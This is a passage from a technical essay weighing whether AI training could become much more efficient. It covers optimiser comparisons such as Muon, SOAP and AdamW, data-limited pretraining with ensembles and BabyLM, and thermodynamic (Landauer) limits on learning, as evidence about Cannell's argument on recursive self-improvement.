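With n parameters and a full Hessian, solving for that one Newton step takes about n³/3 operations, while a step of gradient descent or conjugate gradients takes about 2n². Newton's method therefore takes fewer operations in total than conjugate gradients only below about 4,400 parameters, and fewer than gradient descent only below about 414,000. For a billion parameters, a single Newton step would take about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, or roughly thirty times Cannell's guess for the whole training of GPT-4.

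A method's overall speedup is the factor by which it reduces the number of steps, divided by the factor by which it lengthens each step. A method that needs a fifth as many steps is no faster if each step takes five times as long.

The example also assumes exact gradients. When gradients are estimated from small random batches, noise soon slows learning more than the valley's shape does, so knowing the curvature helps much less. It helps most with large batches, which average out the noise.

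### From Adam to Muon

Practical optimisers lie between gradient descent and Newton's method. They all multiply the gradient g by some matrix P, the preconditioner:

θ ← θ − ηPg

In gradient descent, P leaves the gradient unchanged, and in Newton's method, P is H⁻¹. Most of a language model's parameters are arranged in matrices. Let W be one of these matrices, with m rows and n columns, and let G now be its gradient, which has the same shape.

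If M is Adam's running average of the gradient and V is its running average of the squared entries, the update is

W ← W − η M/√V

This takes a few operations per weight. In the valley above, Adam could compensate for the difference between x and y. If the valley ran diagonally, though, both parameters would have gradients of similar size and Adam would treat them alike. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay).

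Shampoo records how the rows of the gradient vary together, and does the same for the columns:

L ← L + GGᵀ,  R ← R + GᵀG,  W ← W − η L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4)

For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a full preconditioner would have about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, while L and R together have about 34 million.

SOAP combines the two ideas. It finds the eigenvectors of L and R, which are directions along which the rows and columns vary independently, and puts them in matrices Q_L and Q_R. It rotates the gradient into these directions, runs Adam there, and rotates the result back:

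W ← W − η Q_L Adam(Q_Lᵀ G Q_R) Q_Rᵀ

The rotation would line up a diagonal valley with the axes, so that Adam could handle it. However, SOAP uses more memory than Adam, storing about six numbers per weight for a square matrix instead of two.

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, stores only one. Any matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations and the entries of Σ, the singular values, give the strength of each direction. Muon breaks up the averaged gradient M in this way and drops Σ:

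W ← W − η UVᵀ

Every direction then gets a step of the same size, including those with weak gradients. Calculating U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon uses a formula made of matrix multiplications, which chips do very quickly. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, repeat it five times per update. Each repetition turns a singular value x into

3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

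After five repetitions, a direction that started at 0.9 ends at 0.68 and one that started at 0.01 ends at 0.70.

These methods are closely related. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* that Shampoo without its running averages is Muon. Shah, Polloreno and colleagues (2025) show in *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* that SOAP also reduces to Muon under simplifying assumptions. *Preconditioning Benefits of Spectral Orthogonalization in Muon* (2026) proves that, on two simple matrix problems, the number of steps a simplified Muon needs does not depend on the condition number. Newton's method has the same advantage in the valley, but nobody has proved anything similar for a language model.

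Muon also adds little computation. According to *Normalize-Then-Precondition* (2026), the extra computation for an m × n matrix grows with m × n × s for each repetition, where s is the smaller of m and n. For a square matrix, five repetitions take about 30m³ operations, while computing the gradient takes about 6m² per token. With B tokens in a batch, the overhead is therefore about 5m/B of the gradient computation. For Meta's Llama 3 405B, which has a width of 16,384 and batches of 16 million tokens, that would be 0.5%.

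*Dion* (2025) warns that the 0.5% figure assumes no two chips repeat each other's work; existing distributed versions of Muon could not avoid such repetition. In NVIDIA's measurements, switching from AdamW to Muon reduced the rate of useful computation by 2% on Kimi K2, a large language model, and by 4% on a smaller one. By the break-even rule, Muon needs to save only a few per cent of the steps to be worthwhile.

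### Races against AdamW

Cannell wrote in 2023 that almost no new optimiser reduced wall-clock training time, but a few now do. *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (Abreu, Kakade and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shampoo won AlgoPerf, a competition that times optimisers, beating Adam by 28%. Taken strictly, Cannell's premise is therefore out of date, but it could still be roughly right if the gains are small and do not grow.

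Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Moonshot AI, found a large gain. They trained models of 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters with AdamW and with Muon, and fitted a curve to each set of results:

| Optimiser | Fitted loss after compute C |
|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.608 × C^(−0.054) |
| Muon | 2.506 × C^(−0.052) |

Muon needed about 52% of the FLOPs that AdamW needed to reach the same loss. But the AdamW curve is slightly steeper, so Muon's advantage shrinks as training runs grow. With compute C in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs each), AdamW needs about 2.1 times as much compute as a Muon run of one petaflop/s-day, but only about 1.4 times as much as a Muon run of 10²⁵ FLOPs. The 1.4 figure is very rough, because small errors in the exponents would change it a lot.

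The curves also show that a small tuning error can distort a comparison between optimisers. Loss falls so slowly with compute that AdamW needs about 20% more compute to reduce it by 1%. If bad settings increase AdamW's loss by 1%, a rival that is no better will look about 20% faster.

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that researchers had often compared new optimisers with poorly tuned baselines. They found that raising only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW about twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters. Researchers had claimed a twofold speedup for many published rivals over similarly poorly tuned baselines.

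They compared eleven optimisers on models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. The training data ranged from one to eight times the amount given by the "Chinchilla" rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter. For each optimiser, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly reduced the loss, and stopped when no further change helped. They did this for six combinations of model size and data, retuned only the most sensitive settings for six more, and extrapolated the settings to the largest model. They measured speedup by working out how much more data AdamW would have needed to reach the same final loss.

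No optimiser tested was more than about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The best ones, including Muon and SOAP, all used matrix preconditioners, but at 1.2 billion parameters they were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW. At that size, their lower loss did not lead to better results on other tests. With 193 billion training tokens, the average score over ten benchmarks was 67.15 for AdamW and 66.98 for Muon. According to a curve fitted to these runs, Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

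Wen and colleagues measured speedups in tokens rather than time because good implementations add less than 10% to the time per step. That overhead matters little for a speedup of 1.4, but a 10% overhead would cancel a speedup of 1.1. With the 2% to 4% overhead that NVIDIA measured, a speedup of 1.06 to 1.08 would remain.

It is unclear why Liu and colleagues found a much larger speedup. They tuned AdamW and then gave Muon the same settings, which should have favoured AdamW, if anything. But their search may have missed AdamW's best settings. They used a learning rate of about 0.0009 for a model of 545 million parameters, whereas Wen and colleagues generally found that rates between 0.004 and 0.008 worked best for models of 520 million. The two groups used different data and batch sizes, so this is only a possible explanation.

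Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of optimisers could change near the end of training, when the learning rate falls. This casts some doubt on another of Liu and colleagues' comparisons. They trained two copies of a 16-billion-parameter model, one with Muon and one with AdamW, and tested both after 1.2 trillion tokens, when the learning rate was still well above its final value. The Muon copy scored 37.2 against 29.3 on a programming test and 60.4 against 60.2 on a broad exam, but did worse on a test of reasoning.

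The ranking also depends on the amount of data and the batch size. Muon was the best optimiser at one to four times the Chinchilla ratio, but SOAP and another matrix method, Kron, overtook it at eight times. A separate benchmark by Semenov and colleagues ranked two improved variants of Adam above Muon. Wen and colleagues think the main reason was the benchmark's small batches, where reducing noise matters more than correcting for curvature.

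Muon's advantage over plain SGD, the optimiser Cannell named in his argument, can grow with more data. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) describes a test on a model of about 100 million parameters, trained on up to 10 billion tokens with the best of seven learning rates for each method. As the data increased, the part of the loss that training could still remove fell at a faster rate with Muon than with SGD. The argument that optimisers can't get much faster is therefore much stronger when the baseline is a well-tuned AdamW than when it is SGD.

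### Larger models, larger batches

So far, Muon has not fallen behind AdamW in larger models. Khona and colleagues, at NVIDIA, trained much larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. One had 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion were active at a time, and trained on 3 trillion tokens. The other had 72 billion, with 8 billion active, and trained on 1 trillion. Each run took about 5 × 10²² FLOPs. Muon had a lower loss than AdamW in both cases, though its benchmark scores were less consistent:

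| Average score | 30B, AdamW | 30B, Muon | 72B, AdamW | 72B, Muon, double batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.38 | 73.71 | 74.59 | 74.89 |
| Programming | 62.22 | 62.23 | 58.97 | 63.48 |
| Mathematics | 79.65 | 82.52 | 84.04 | 80.79 |
| Common sense | 81.89 | 82.38 | 82.66 | 83.31 |

These results do not directly contradict the smaller benchmark. The benchmark's prediction for a 7-billion-parameter model assumed about 20 training tokens per parameter, whereas the 30-billion model was trained on about 1,000 tokens per active parameter and the 72-billion model on about 125. Wen and colleagues had also found that matrix methods gain from more data. Khona and colleagues tuned less carefully, making the average update size equal across optimisers instead of searching for each one's best settings. For the larger model, only the Muon run started with small batches and gradually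 increased them, which may itself have helped. Khona and colleagues give no overall speedup factor, so their results show that the advantage can persist at this scale, but its size remains uncertain.

The optimisers differed most clearly with very large batches. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, so training needs fewer steps. Beyond the critical batch size, doubling the batch no longer halves the number of steps, so the extra examples are partly wasted. AdamW performed worse as Khona and colleagues increased the batch size, while Muon and SOAP continued to train well with up to 100 million tokens per batch. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* reports the same advantage for Muon and concludes that it improves the best available trade-off between compute and training time.

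This gain matters for recursive self-improvement even if total FLOPs stay the same. Training steps must run one after another, but many chips can share the work of each step. With a batch four times as large, a developer with four times as many chips could finish in roughly a quarter of the time. Each generation of AI could therefore take less time to retrain than Cannell estimates, even without any increase in intelligence per FLOP.

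More elaborate methods may also become more computationally demanding as models grow. The standard version of SOAP saves computation by updating its eigenvectors once every ten steps. Khona and colleagues found that this made training unstable with large batches, and it failed badly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They solved the problem by updating the eigenvectors at every step using the latest gradient. SOAP then did slightly better than Muon for most of a run, but each step took more computation, so comparing them by number of steps alone overstates SOAP's advantage.

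### An ideal second-order method

Comparing existing optimisers cannot show how good an undiscovered one might be. Abreu and colleagues therefore tested an approximation to Newton's method that is far too cumbersome for ordinary use. The true Hessian of a neural network can have negative curvature, which can send Newton's method uphill. They replaced it with the Gauss-Newton matrix

JᵀSJ

where J describes how the network's outputs change with its parameters, and S describes how the loss curves as those outputs change. This matrix ignores the curvature of the network itself, and it never has negative curvature.

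For their larger model, with 150 million parameters, the matrix would have about 2 × 10¹⁶ entries. They avoided building it by replacing the network with a linear approximation around its current parameters, and the loss with a quadratic one. They then used Muon to find the minimum of this simpler problem, and tested how far to move the real parameters in that direction. All the methods started from the same model, which had already gone through a short warm-up with AdamW. Abreu and colleagues counted the further steps each one took to reach a loss of 3.25, with batches so large that increasing them further would hardly have helped:

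| Method | Steps | Tokens per step | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton | 54 | 240 million | 13 billion |
| Gauss-Newton, one layer at a time | 78 | 120 million | 9 billion |
| SOAP | 292 | 240 million | 70 billion |
| Muon | about 860 | 40 million | about 35 billion |

Gauss-Newton took 5.4 times fewer steps than SOAP. The version that treats each layer separately did nearly as well, so an optimiser that needs less compute might achieve much of this gain without tracking how the layers affect each other. In another test, using the exact loss instead of its quadratic approximation made little difference.

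The 5.4-fold reduction is in the number of steps, not in training time. Each Gauss-Newton step contained roughly 1,800 smaller Muon steps, so the 54 steps required almost 100,000 Muon steps, run one after another. Abreu and colleagues say that their implementation ran about 1.5 times slower than standard training, and they present it as a tool for analysis. A practical version would need to solve the inner problem with little computation or spread the work across many chips.

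Gauss-Newton does not save data compared with ordinary training either. When every method had 3 billion tokens, it did about as well as SOAP with batches of up to 4 million tokens and did better only with larger ones. With 120 million tokens per batch, Gauss-Newton reached a loss of 3.45 in 20 steps, while AdamW remained above 4.4. But AdamW reached 3.4 from the same amount of data with batches of 1.2 million tokens. Abreu and colleagues treat small-batch Muon as the upper limit for their method, since Muon solves the inner problem. The method could therefore recover much of the efficiency lost with huge batches, but could not exceed what small batches already achieve.

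This fits the theory of noisy gradients, and it is good evidence that better knowledge of curvature would not make training ten times more efficient per FLOP. But the evidence comes from small models and one imperfect method. Abreu and colleagues suspect they did not always find the exact Gauss-Newton step, and a different inner optimiser would have a different limit.

### The same network, sooner

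All these experiments fix the architecture, the objective and the source of the data, and compare how quickly gradient training reduces the loss. Within those limits, Cannell's premise is close to correct. The gain over a well-tuned AdamW is somewhere between a few per cent and a factor of two, and nobody has demonstrated a tenfold gain at equal compute. On Liu and colleagues' AdamW curve, even doubling training efficiency reduces the loss by less than 4% at fixed compute. An AI that searched for better optimisers of this kind would probably find some, but each would have to improve on settings that were already carefully tuned.

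Wen and colleagues also found that the relationship between training loss and loss on new text was much the same for every optimiser. A faster optimiser reached a good network sooner, but that network did not generalise better than others with the same training loss. This agrees with what Mingard and colleagues concluded about the network's built-in biases, and it suggests that a better architecture could offer larger gains than any of the optimisers compared here.

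The experiments also used enough text that the learner rarely trained on the same passage many times, so they do not test Cannell's exception for learners with too little data. When data is scarce, an optimiser that uses ten times as much computation per example but learns 20% more from each one could be well worth using.

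## How much more could be learned from the same data?

Cannell made an exception for learners that are short of data, and AI developers are increasingly in that position. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computation used for pre-training, the main phase of training on general text, grows fourfold a year, while web text grows by about 3%. At those rates, five years bring a thousand times as much computation and only 16% more text. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 forecast that training sets would match the entire stock of public human-written text in 2026. A developer with spare chips and no new text cares mostly about how much a model learns from each example, and the Bayesian posterior is ideal by that measure.

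### Limited text, unlimited computation

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get with only 200 million tokens of web text but unlimited computation. They first tried the usual remedies, repeating the text and enlarging the model. Both eventually caused overfitting, where a network memorises quirks of its training text and its loss on new text rises. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

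Much stronger weight decay solved this problem. Because it keeps pulling the parameters towards zero, weight decay acts rather like a prior that favours small weights. Developers usually set it to 0.1, but the best value for the largest models was 3.2. Once Kim and colleagues had retuned the weight decay, the learning rate and the number of passes for each size, larger models were always better. With N parameters, in billions, the loss was about

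3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

so an infinitely large model would reach 3.43. (These losses use natural logarithms, not bits.)

They then trained several copies of a network, each with a different random start and data order, and averaged the copies' predictions. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models already beat the limit for a single model of any size. To compare recipes, they estimated how much more data the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss:

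| Recipe | Loss | Data efficiency, extrapolated to unlimited size | Data efficiency of the best model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 (limit) | 2.29 | 2.09 |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 (limit) | 5.17 | 3.75 |

Repeating the study with up to 1.6 billion tokens gave similar factors. Kim and colleagues' fitted curves suggest that the gain would persist with more data, but each curve is fitted to only four points, all far below the trillions of tokens in a modern training set.

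The gain takes a lot of computation. The best ensemble had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each. If each was trained on 16 passes through the text, as Kim and colleagues' tuning rule implies, training took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. By the Chinchilla rule, the same computation could train one model of about a billion parameters on 20 billion fresh tokens, a hundred times as much text. The ensemble therefore makes sense only when that much text isn't available.

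However, using the result need not take much compute. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then distilled the ensemble by training a single new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of this text and the original. The new model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best 300-million-parameter model trained directly, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. A model of this size can therefore make better predictions than it learned to make through direct training on the same 200 million tokens.

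A 300-million-parameter model trained from scratch on the output of just one model of the same design reached a loss of about 3.43, better than its teacher's. The teacher's output contains no information about the world beyond what was in its training text, so an ideal learner with that text would gain nothing from it, but a learner with limited computation can still improve, as AlphaZero did by playing against itself.

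Kim and colleagues also report a much larger gain in mathematics, where they continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests, while a single model trained on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. They describe this as a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency, but part of it comes from better settings. The model trained on 73 billion tokens used the original settings, and smaller batches alone raised the score of a model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

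### Why averaging reveals a gap

If each training run resembles a draw from a posterior, an ensemble comes closer to the posterior predictive than a single model does, because it averages the predictions of several draws. Suppose two models assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 to the correct next token. Their losses are 0.74 and 2.32 bits, an average of 1.53. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.4, for a loss of 1.32 bits. The loss of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average loss of the individual models, and the improvement is larger when the models disagree more.

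If every run had produced the exact posterior predictive, all the runs would make the same predictions, and averaging them would change nothing. So a large gain from averaging is evidence that a single run falls well short of the best use of its data. Kim and colleagues found that the gap between an ensemble's loss and its limit shrank roughly as 1/K for K members, as we would expect from averaging K independent noisy estimates. They also found that large ensembles worked best with twice as many passes over the data and half the weight decay. These settings make each member overfit more, but as in the coin example, poor individual predictions can still average to a good one.

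The match with Bayesian averaging is only approximate. Kim and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the probabilities, whereas Bayes' rule averages the probabilities themselves, and the runs may not sample the posterior accurately. Averaging also explains only part of the fivefold gain, since strong weight decay accounts for a factor of 2.29 and ensembling for a further factor of about 2.3. An ideal learner with a better prior might do better still, so these experiments give only a minimum for the gap between standard training and the best possible use of the data.

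### Later gains, and when they pay

Baron and colleagues found that when an earlier recipe for training on limited data was applied to 100 million tokens, its loss fell to 3.35 at about 10¹⁹ FLOPs and then rose with more computation. The recipe used the same weight decay at every scale, although larger models and more passes over the data need more of it. With better settings and ensembles, Baron and colleagues brought the loss below 3.20 at 10²⁰ FLOPs. That improvement is equivalent to narrowing the choice of next token from about 28 equally likely options to about 24.

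They also worked out when an ensemble is the best use of a fixed amount of computation. With U distinct tokens of text, training two models instead of one starts to pay at about

14,000 × U^1.9 FLOPs

For 100 million tokens, this is 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. For 10 trillion, it would be 7 × 10²⁸, about 7,000 times Cannell's guess for GPT-4. If computation keeps growing fourfold a year, it would take a little over six years to grow 7,000-fold. Baron and colleagues tested no more than 400 million tokens, so this extrapolates far beyond their results, but it suggests the largest developers may not yet be short enough of data for ensembles to be worthwhile.

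Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, trained ensembles with less compute. Their method raises and lowers the learning rate in cycles of two passes through the data and saves a copy of the network at the end of each cycle. After a warm-up, each copy also learns from the predictions of the one before it. The copies are then averaged, with weights chosen by how well the mixture predicts a separate sample of text. Mandal and colleagues present this weighting as a practical substitute for Solomonoff induction's weighting by simplicity. Some copies that were not especially good on their own received large weights because they complemented the others.

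With 1.8 billion parameters and 100 million tokens, q0 reached an estimated data efficiency of 12.9. This is not comparable with Kim and colleagues' 5.17, because q0 was measured against a different baseline, a simple recipe called nanochat. On the same scale as q0, an ordinary ensemble of eight models already scored about 10, and q0 scored about 12 with the same number of passes as the ensemble.

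Other methods change the training task or the text. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) randomly hid parts of the input while the network learned to predict the next token, and estimated that this helped as much as having 1.3 times as much text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) used another language model to rewrite each document 32 times, which was equivalent to having 1.48 times as much text. Inserting 32 generated explanations into each document, to connect its earlier parts with its later ones, was equivalent to 1.80 times as much. These gains added to those from ensembling. But the model that wrote the new text, Llama 3.1 8B, had been trained on far more than the 200 million tokens in the experiment, so some of the improvement may come from its knowledge. The researchers expect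 the method to work with a generator trained on the same data, but they could not afford to train a capable one.

### A child's worth of words

In BabyLM, an annual contest that began in 2023, researchers train language models on at most 100 million words, about as much language as a child needs to learn to speak. A smaller track allows 10 million. The contest tests whether better learning algorithms can make up for having less text.

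Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that new architectures and training objectives worked best. The most popular idea, arranging the text in a helpful order such as from easy to hard, was less effective. One of the winners was a diffusion model, which learns by filling in hidden words. However, entries beat the organisers' baselines, which included the previous year's winning design, only in the 10-million-word track and a track that allowed feedback from a larger model. In the larger tracks, the organisers capped training at 1 billion words in total, or ten passes through 100 million words, because extra passes had helped in 2024 and favoured teams with more computers. The contest therefore does not measure what unlimited computation could achieve.

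The fourth BabyLM contest is part of the EMNLP 2026 conference and has a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese. One of its tests, BLiMP, checks whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a nearly identical pair a higher probability. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score on the leaderboard on 6 May was 80.75%, where guessing would give 50%. Models can evidently learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters.

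Models trained on so little text have more trouble learning new tasks from examples. Charpentier and colleagues considered testing them with examples in the prompt, but found that in-context learning did not develop reliably. They cite earlier work in which the circuits needed for it appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Children, by contrast, can often pick up a new game after watching a few rounds.

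### What counts as data?

Someone who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 130 million by the age of 18. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) reports that current language models are trained on trillions of words. NVIDIA, for example, trained its 30-billion-parameter test model on 3 trillion tokens, or roughly 2.2 trillion words, about 17,000 times as many as the 18-year-old heard.

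Cannell's count makes the difference much smaller. He counts everything a person thinks, not just the words they hear, and gets 10 billion tokens in a lifetime. By this count, NVIDIA's model was trained on the equivalent of 300 lifetimes. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell estimated about 50 lifetimes for GPT-3's training data.

Counting the other senses, a child could receive more data than a language model. If the eyes send the brain one megabyte per second for 16 hours a day, an 18-year-old has received about 380 terabytes. Three trillion tokens take up about 12 terabytes as plain text. Much of what the eyes send is repetitive, though, and people blind from birth still learn to speak and reason. In BabyLM's image track, half of the words came with pictures, but no entry beat the baselines in 2024 or 2025. Charpentier and colleagues say the track's design may be part of the reason.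 A child can also choose what to look at, touch things and ask questions, which a model trained on a fixed body of text cannot do.

Models also learn far more facts than any person, including details of medicine, law and history in dozens of languages. No learning algorithm could work out the date of an obscure battle without reading about it or finding some other evidence. Models therefore need some of their reading just to learn these facts, and they would compare more favorably with people on facts learned than on words read. But the number of facts they learn does not explain why they need so much more text than a person to learn to reason about unfamiliar problems.

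### What evolution supplied

Evolution has shaped a newborn brain's wiring, its learning rules and what it pays attention to, so a child starts with a prior suited to the world, unlike a randomly initialised network. In comments on the speed of inference, OneManyNone thought it reasonable to expect human data efficiency to be at least locally optimal, because evolution selected so strongly against inefficiency. A commenter had pointed out that the genome holds less than a gigabyte, tiny compared with a model's training data. OneManyNone replied that the genome is highly compressed, and that turning it into a person uses information from outside it, including the state of the mother's body.

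Solomonoff induction's guarantee limits how much the genome could help an ideal learner. If the genome is taken as a gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, then an ideal learner without it would have a total log loss at most about 8 billion bits higher than a learner that started with it, plus the number of bits needed to describe how a genome builds a brain. Over 3 trillion tokens, 8 billion bits is less than 0.003 bits per token. If the extra description is short, an ideal learner would have almost no need for the genome after reading that much text.

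Real learners would have to search for a comparable prior, and evolution's search took hundreds of millions of years. The inherited prior may therefore be equivalent to rather little data but an enormous amount of computation. Pre-training can be seen as replacing part of that search. If so, it is fairer to compare a child's learning with what a model learns from new examples after pre-training.

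### Two readings of the brain's advantage

On the optimistic reading, the brain proves that far better data efficiency is possible. It is a physical system that learns to reason at an expert level from a tiny fraction of the text that current models read, so a self-improving AI might find the brain's learning algorithm or a better one. If this reading is right, it also weakens Cannell's claim that evolution and engineers found the same solution.

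On the other reading, the brain's update rule is no better than SGD, and its advantage comes from the inherited prior and from using more computation on each example. Dividing Cannell's upper estimate of the brain's computation over thirty years by 10 billion tokens gives 10¹⁵ FLOPs per token, compared with about 10¹² for GPT-4. His lower estimate gives 10¹³. In Cannell's view, the brain and GPT-4 use a similar total amount of computation in different ways, since the same amount could train a brain-sized model for one lifetime or a model a hundred times smaller for much longer.

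Methods like q0 are a partial test of this explanation. q0's largest run used about 10²¹ FLOPs to make 960 passes over 100 million distinct tokens. That is about 10¹³ FLOPs per distinct token, which matches Cannell's lower estimate for the brain. The resulting ensemble answered only 49% of questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science. Nearly quadrupling the passes, from 256 to 960, raised the estimated data efficiency only from about 12 to 12.9. Extra computation per token therefore helps, but repeated passes and averaging probably can't explain all of the brain's advantage.

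Both readings leave room for self-improvement. An inherited prior is part of a learning algorithm in the broad sense, and an AI that found an equally good one could copy it into every successor. The second reading mainly implies that the AI should look for better architectures and starting weights, a search that could take a lot of computation.

Neither reading shows that the brain is the limit. One of Cannell's critics objected that networks being less data-efficient than brains is extremely weak evidence that nothing can be more data-efficient than a brain. Cannell answered that evolution finds efficient designs quickly, so those who think the brain is inefficient have the burden of proof. But he was measuring predictive gain per bit of sensory data and per unit of computation together, and he accepted that a learner can always get more out of each sample by computing more.

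## Do the laws of physics set the limit?

A learner that does more computation to learn more from each example also uses more energy, and physics sets a minimum on the energy a computation needs. Both sides of the dispute have cited that limit, with figures that concern how much is learned per joule. Yudkowsky supported his guess about the brain's software with an estimate that brains use half a million times more energy than physics requires. Cannell replied that the brain is close to the practical limit for its kind of computer.

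### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must produce heat. A device that stores one bit can be in either of two states. Erasing the bit puts the device in the same state whatever it held before, so two possibilities become one. The device's entropy falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). Total entropy cannot decrease, so the surroundings must absorb heat of at least

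kT ln 2

for each bit, where T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 0.018 electronvolts (eV). Cooling the chip lowers the limit but saves nothing overall. At 30 kelvin each erasure needs a tenth of the energy, but even an ideal refrigerator then uses nine joules of work to pump each joule of heat back up to room temperature.

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought, uses this to estimate a limit on the efficiency of AI chips. One joule is enough to erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two of them and returns one, so it erases 8 bits, plus a few more for intermediate results. Forethought rounds the total to 10, which gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Present chips reach about 10¹³, so their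 efficiency could improve roughly 3 million-fold. The figure of 10 erasures is a guess, and a circuit that needed 100 would have a limit ten times lower. Forethought also cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch that current chip technology can improve only about 200-fold, so going further would require a different technology.

Take a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice Cannell's guess for GPT-4:

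| Hardware | FLOP per joule | Energy for the run |
|---|---|---|
| Present chips | 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹² joules (560 megawatt-hours) |
| Best version of current technology | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁰ joules (2.8 megawatt-hours) |
| Forethought's estimated limit | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 7 × 10⁵ joules (0.19 kilowatt-hours) |

The energy in the last row would run a kettle for about six minutes, but this is still far more than the minimum energy needed to store the result. A model with 600 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up about 10¹³ bits, and writing them over the old contents of a memory need produce only about 3 × 10⁻⁸ joules of heat. Nearly all the energy in the table therefore goes on intermediate results that training computes and then overwrites. Landauer's principle sets the minimum heat for each erasure, but not the number of erasures that learning requires. No law of thermodynamics rules out a learning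 algorithm that reaches equally good parameters in a tenth of the operations, which would use a tenth of the energy on the same chip.

### How much heat must learning produce?

Physicists have also tried to connect heat directly to what a network learns. Goldt and Seifert (2016), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning*, studied a single model neuron that learns a yes-or-no label for each of many input patterns. Thermal noise jostles its weights, a spring-like force keeps them small, and a learning force pushes them towards useful values. They proved that

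information learned ≤ Σ (ΔSₙ + Qₙ/T)

with everything in units of entropy. Here ΔSₙ is the change in the entropy of the nth weight, Qₙ is the heat it gives off, and the information learned is what the neuron's answers reveal about the true labels. The result holds for any learning rule without feedback, whether the neuron uses all the examples together or one at a time.

A million random binary labels contain a million bits. If all the entropy took the form of heat, learning them perfectly would require at least 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules at room temperature. A present-day chip uses about 35 times as much energy for a single floating-point operation.

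The heat can approach zero. For a neuron with one weight and one label, Goldt and Seifert found that a strong but very gradual learning force brings the ratio of information learned to total entropy produced close to its maximum of 1. They then tested Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends should fire together, on many patterns at once. The ratio stayed below 1 however slowly learning went, because of thermal noise and because the Hebbian rule does not use all the information in the examples. A poor learning rule can lower thermodynamic efficiency, but the inequality gives no way to find the best rule.

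D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, applied Landauer's principle to a digital computer that fits the slope of a line. They assumed that the computer discards each data point after using it. With n points, the minimum heat is

kT ln 2 × (n × H(data point) − H(slope))

where H is the entropy, in bits, of the stored numbers. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, a point contains about 52 bits when the signal and the noise are equally strong. Fitting a million points therefore produces at least 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules of heat. The exact formula for the slope takes about four operations per point, so at 10¹³ FLOP per joule the arithmetic alone would use nearly 3 million times as much.

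SGD reaches the answer by a different route, but its minimum is almost the same if it reads the same number of data points. D'Ambrosia and colleagues deliberately left intermediate steps out of their formula, so the minimum depends on how much data the computer reads and at what precision. The formula therefore can't show that a learning algorithm is close to the best.

Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks*, considers a machine that has no bits to erase. It can be pictured as a network in which springs tie each neuron to the value that the layer before it implies. Each input has one position where no spring is stretched. If the input changes slowly, the network moves from one such position to the next and needs no net energy. Landauer's limit does not apply, because it concerns devices with two or more long-lived states. Running the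 network at a useful speed does take energy, about kT for each neuron in the widest layer.

Learning has a minimum cost at any speed, because the finished weights have to stand out from thermal noise. Tkachenko puts it at a few kT per parameter for the whole of training. At one kT each, a model with 671 billion parameters would need about 3 × 10⁻⁹ joules. His rough comparison, in joules per token, is:

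| Task | Present hardware | Landauer minimum, 16-bit digital | Spring network, fastest useful speed | Spring network, very slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a 65-billion-parameter model | 1 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 0 |
| Training a 671-billion-parameter model | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻²² |

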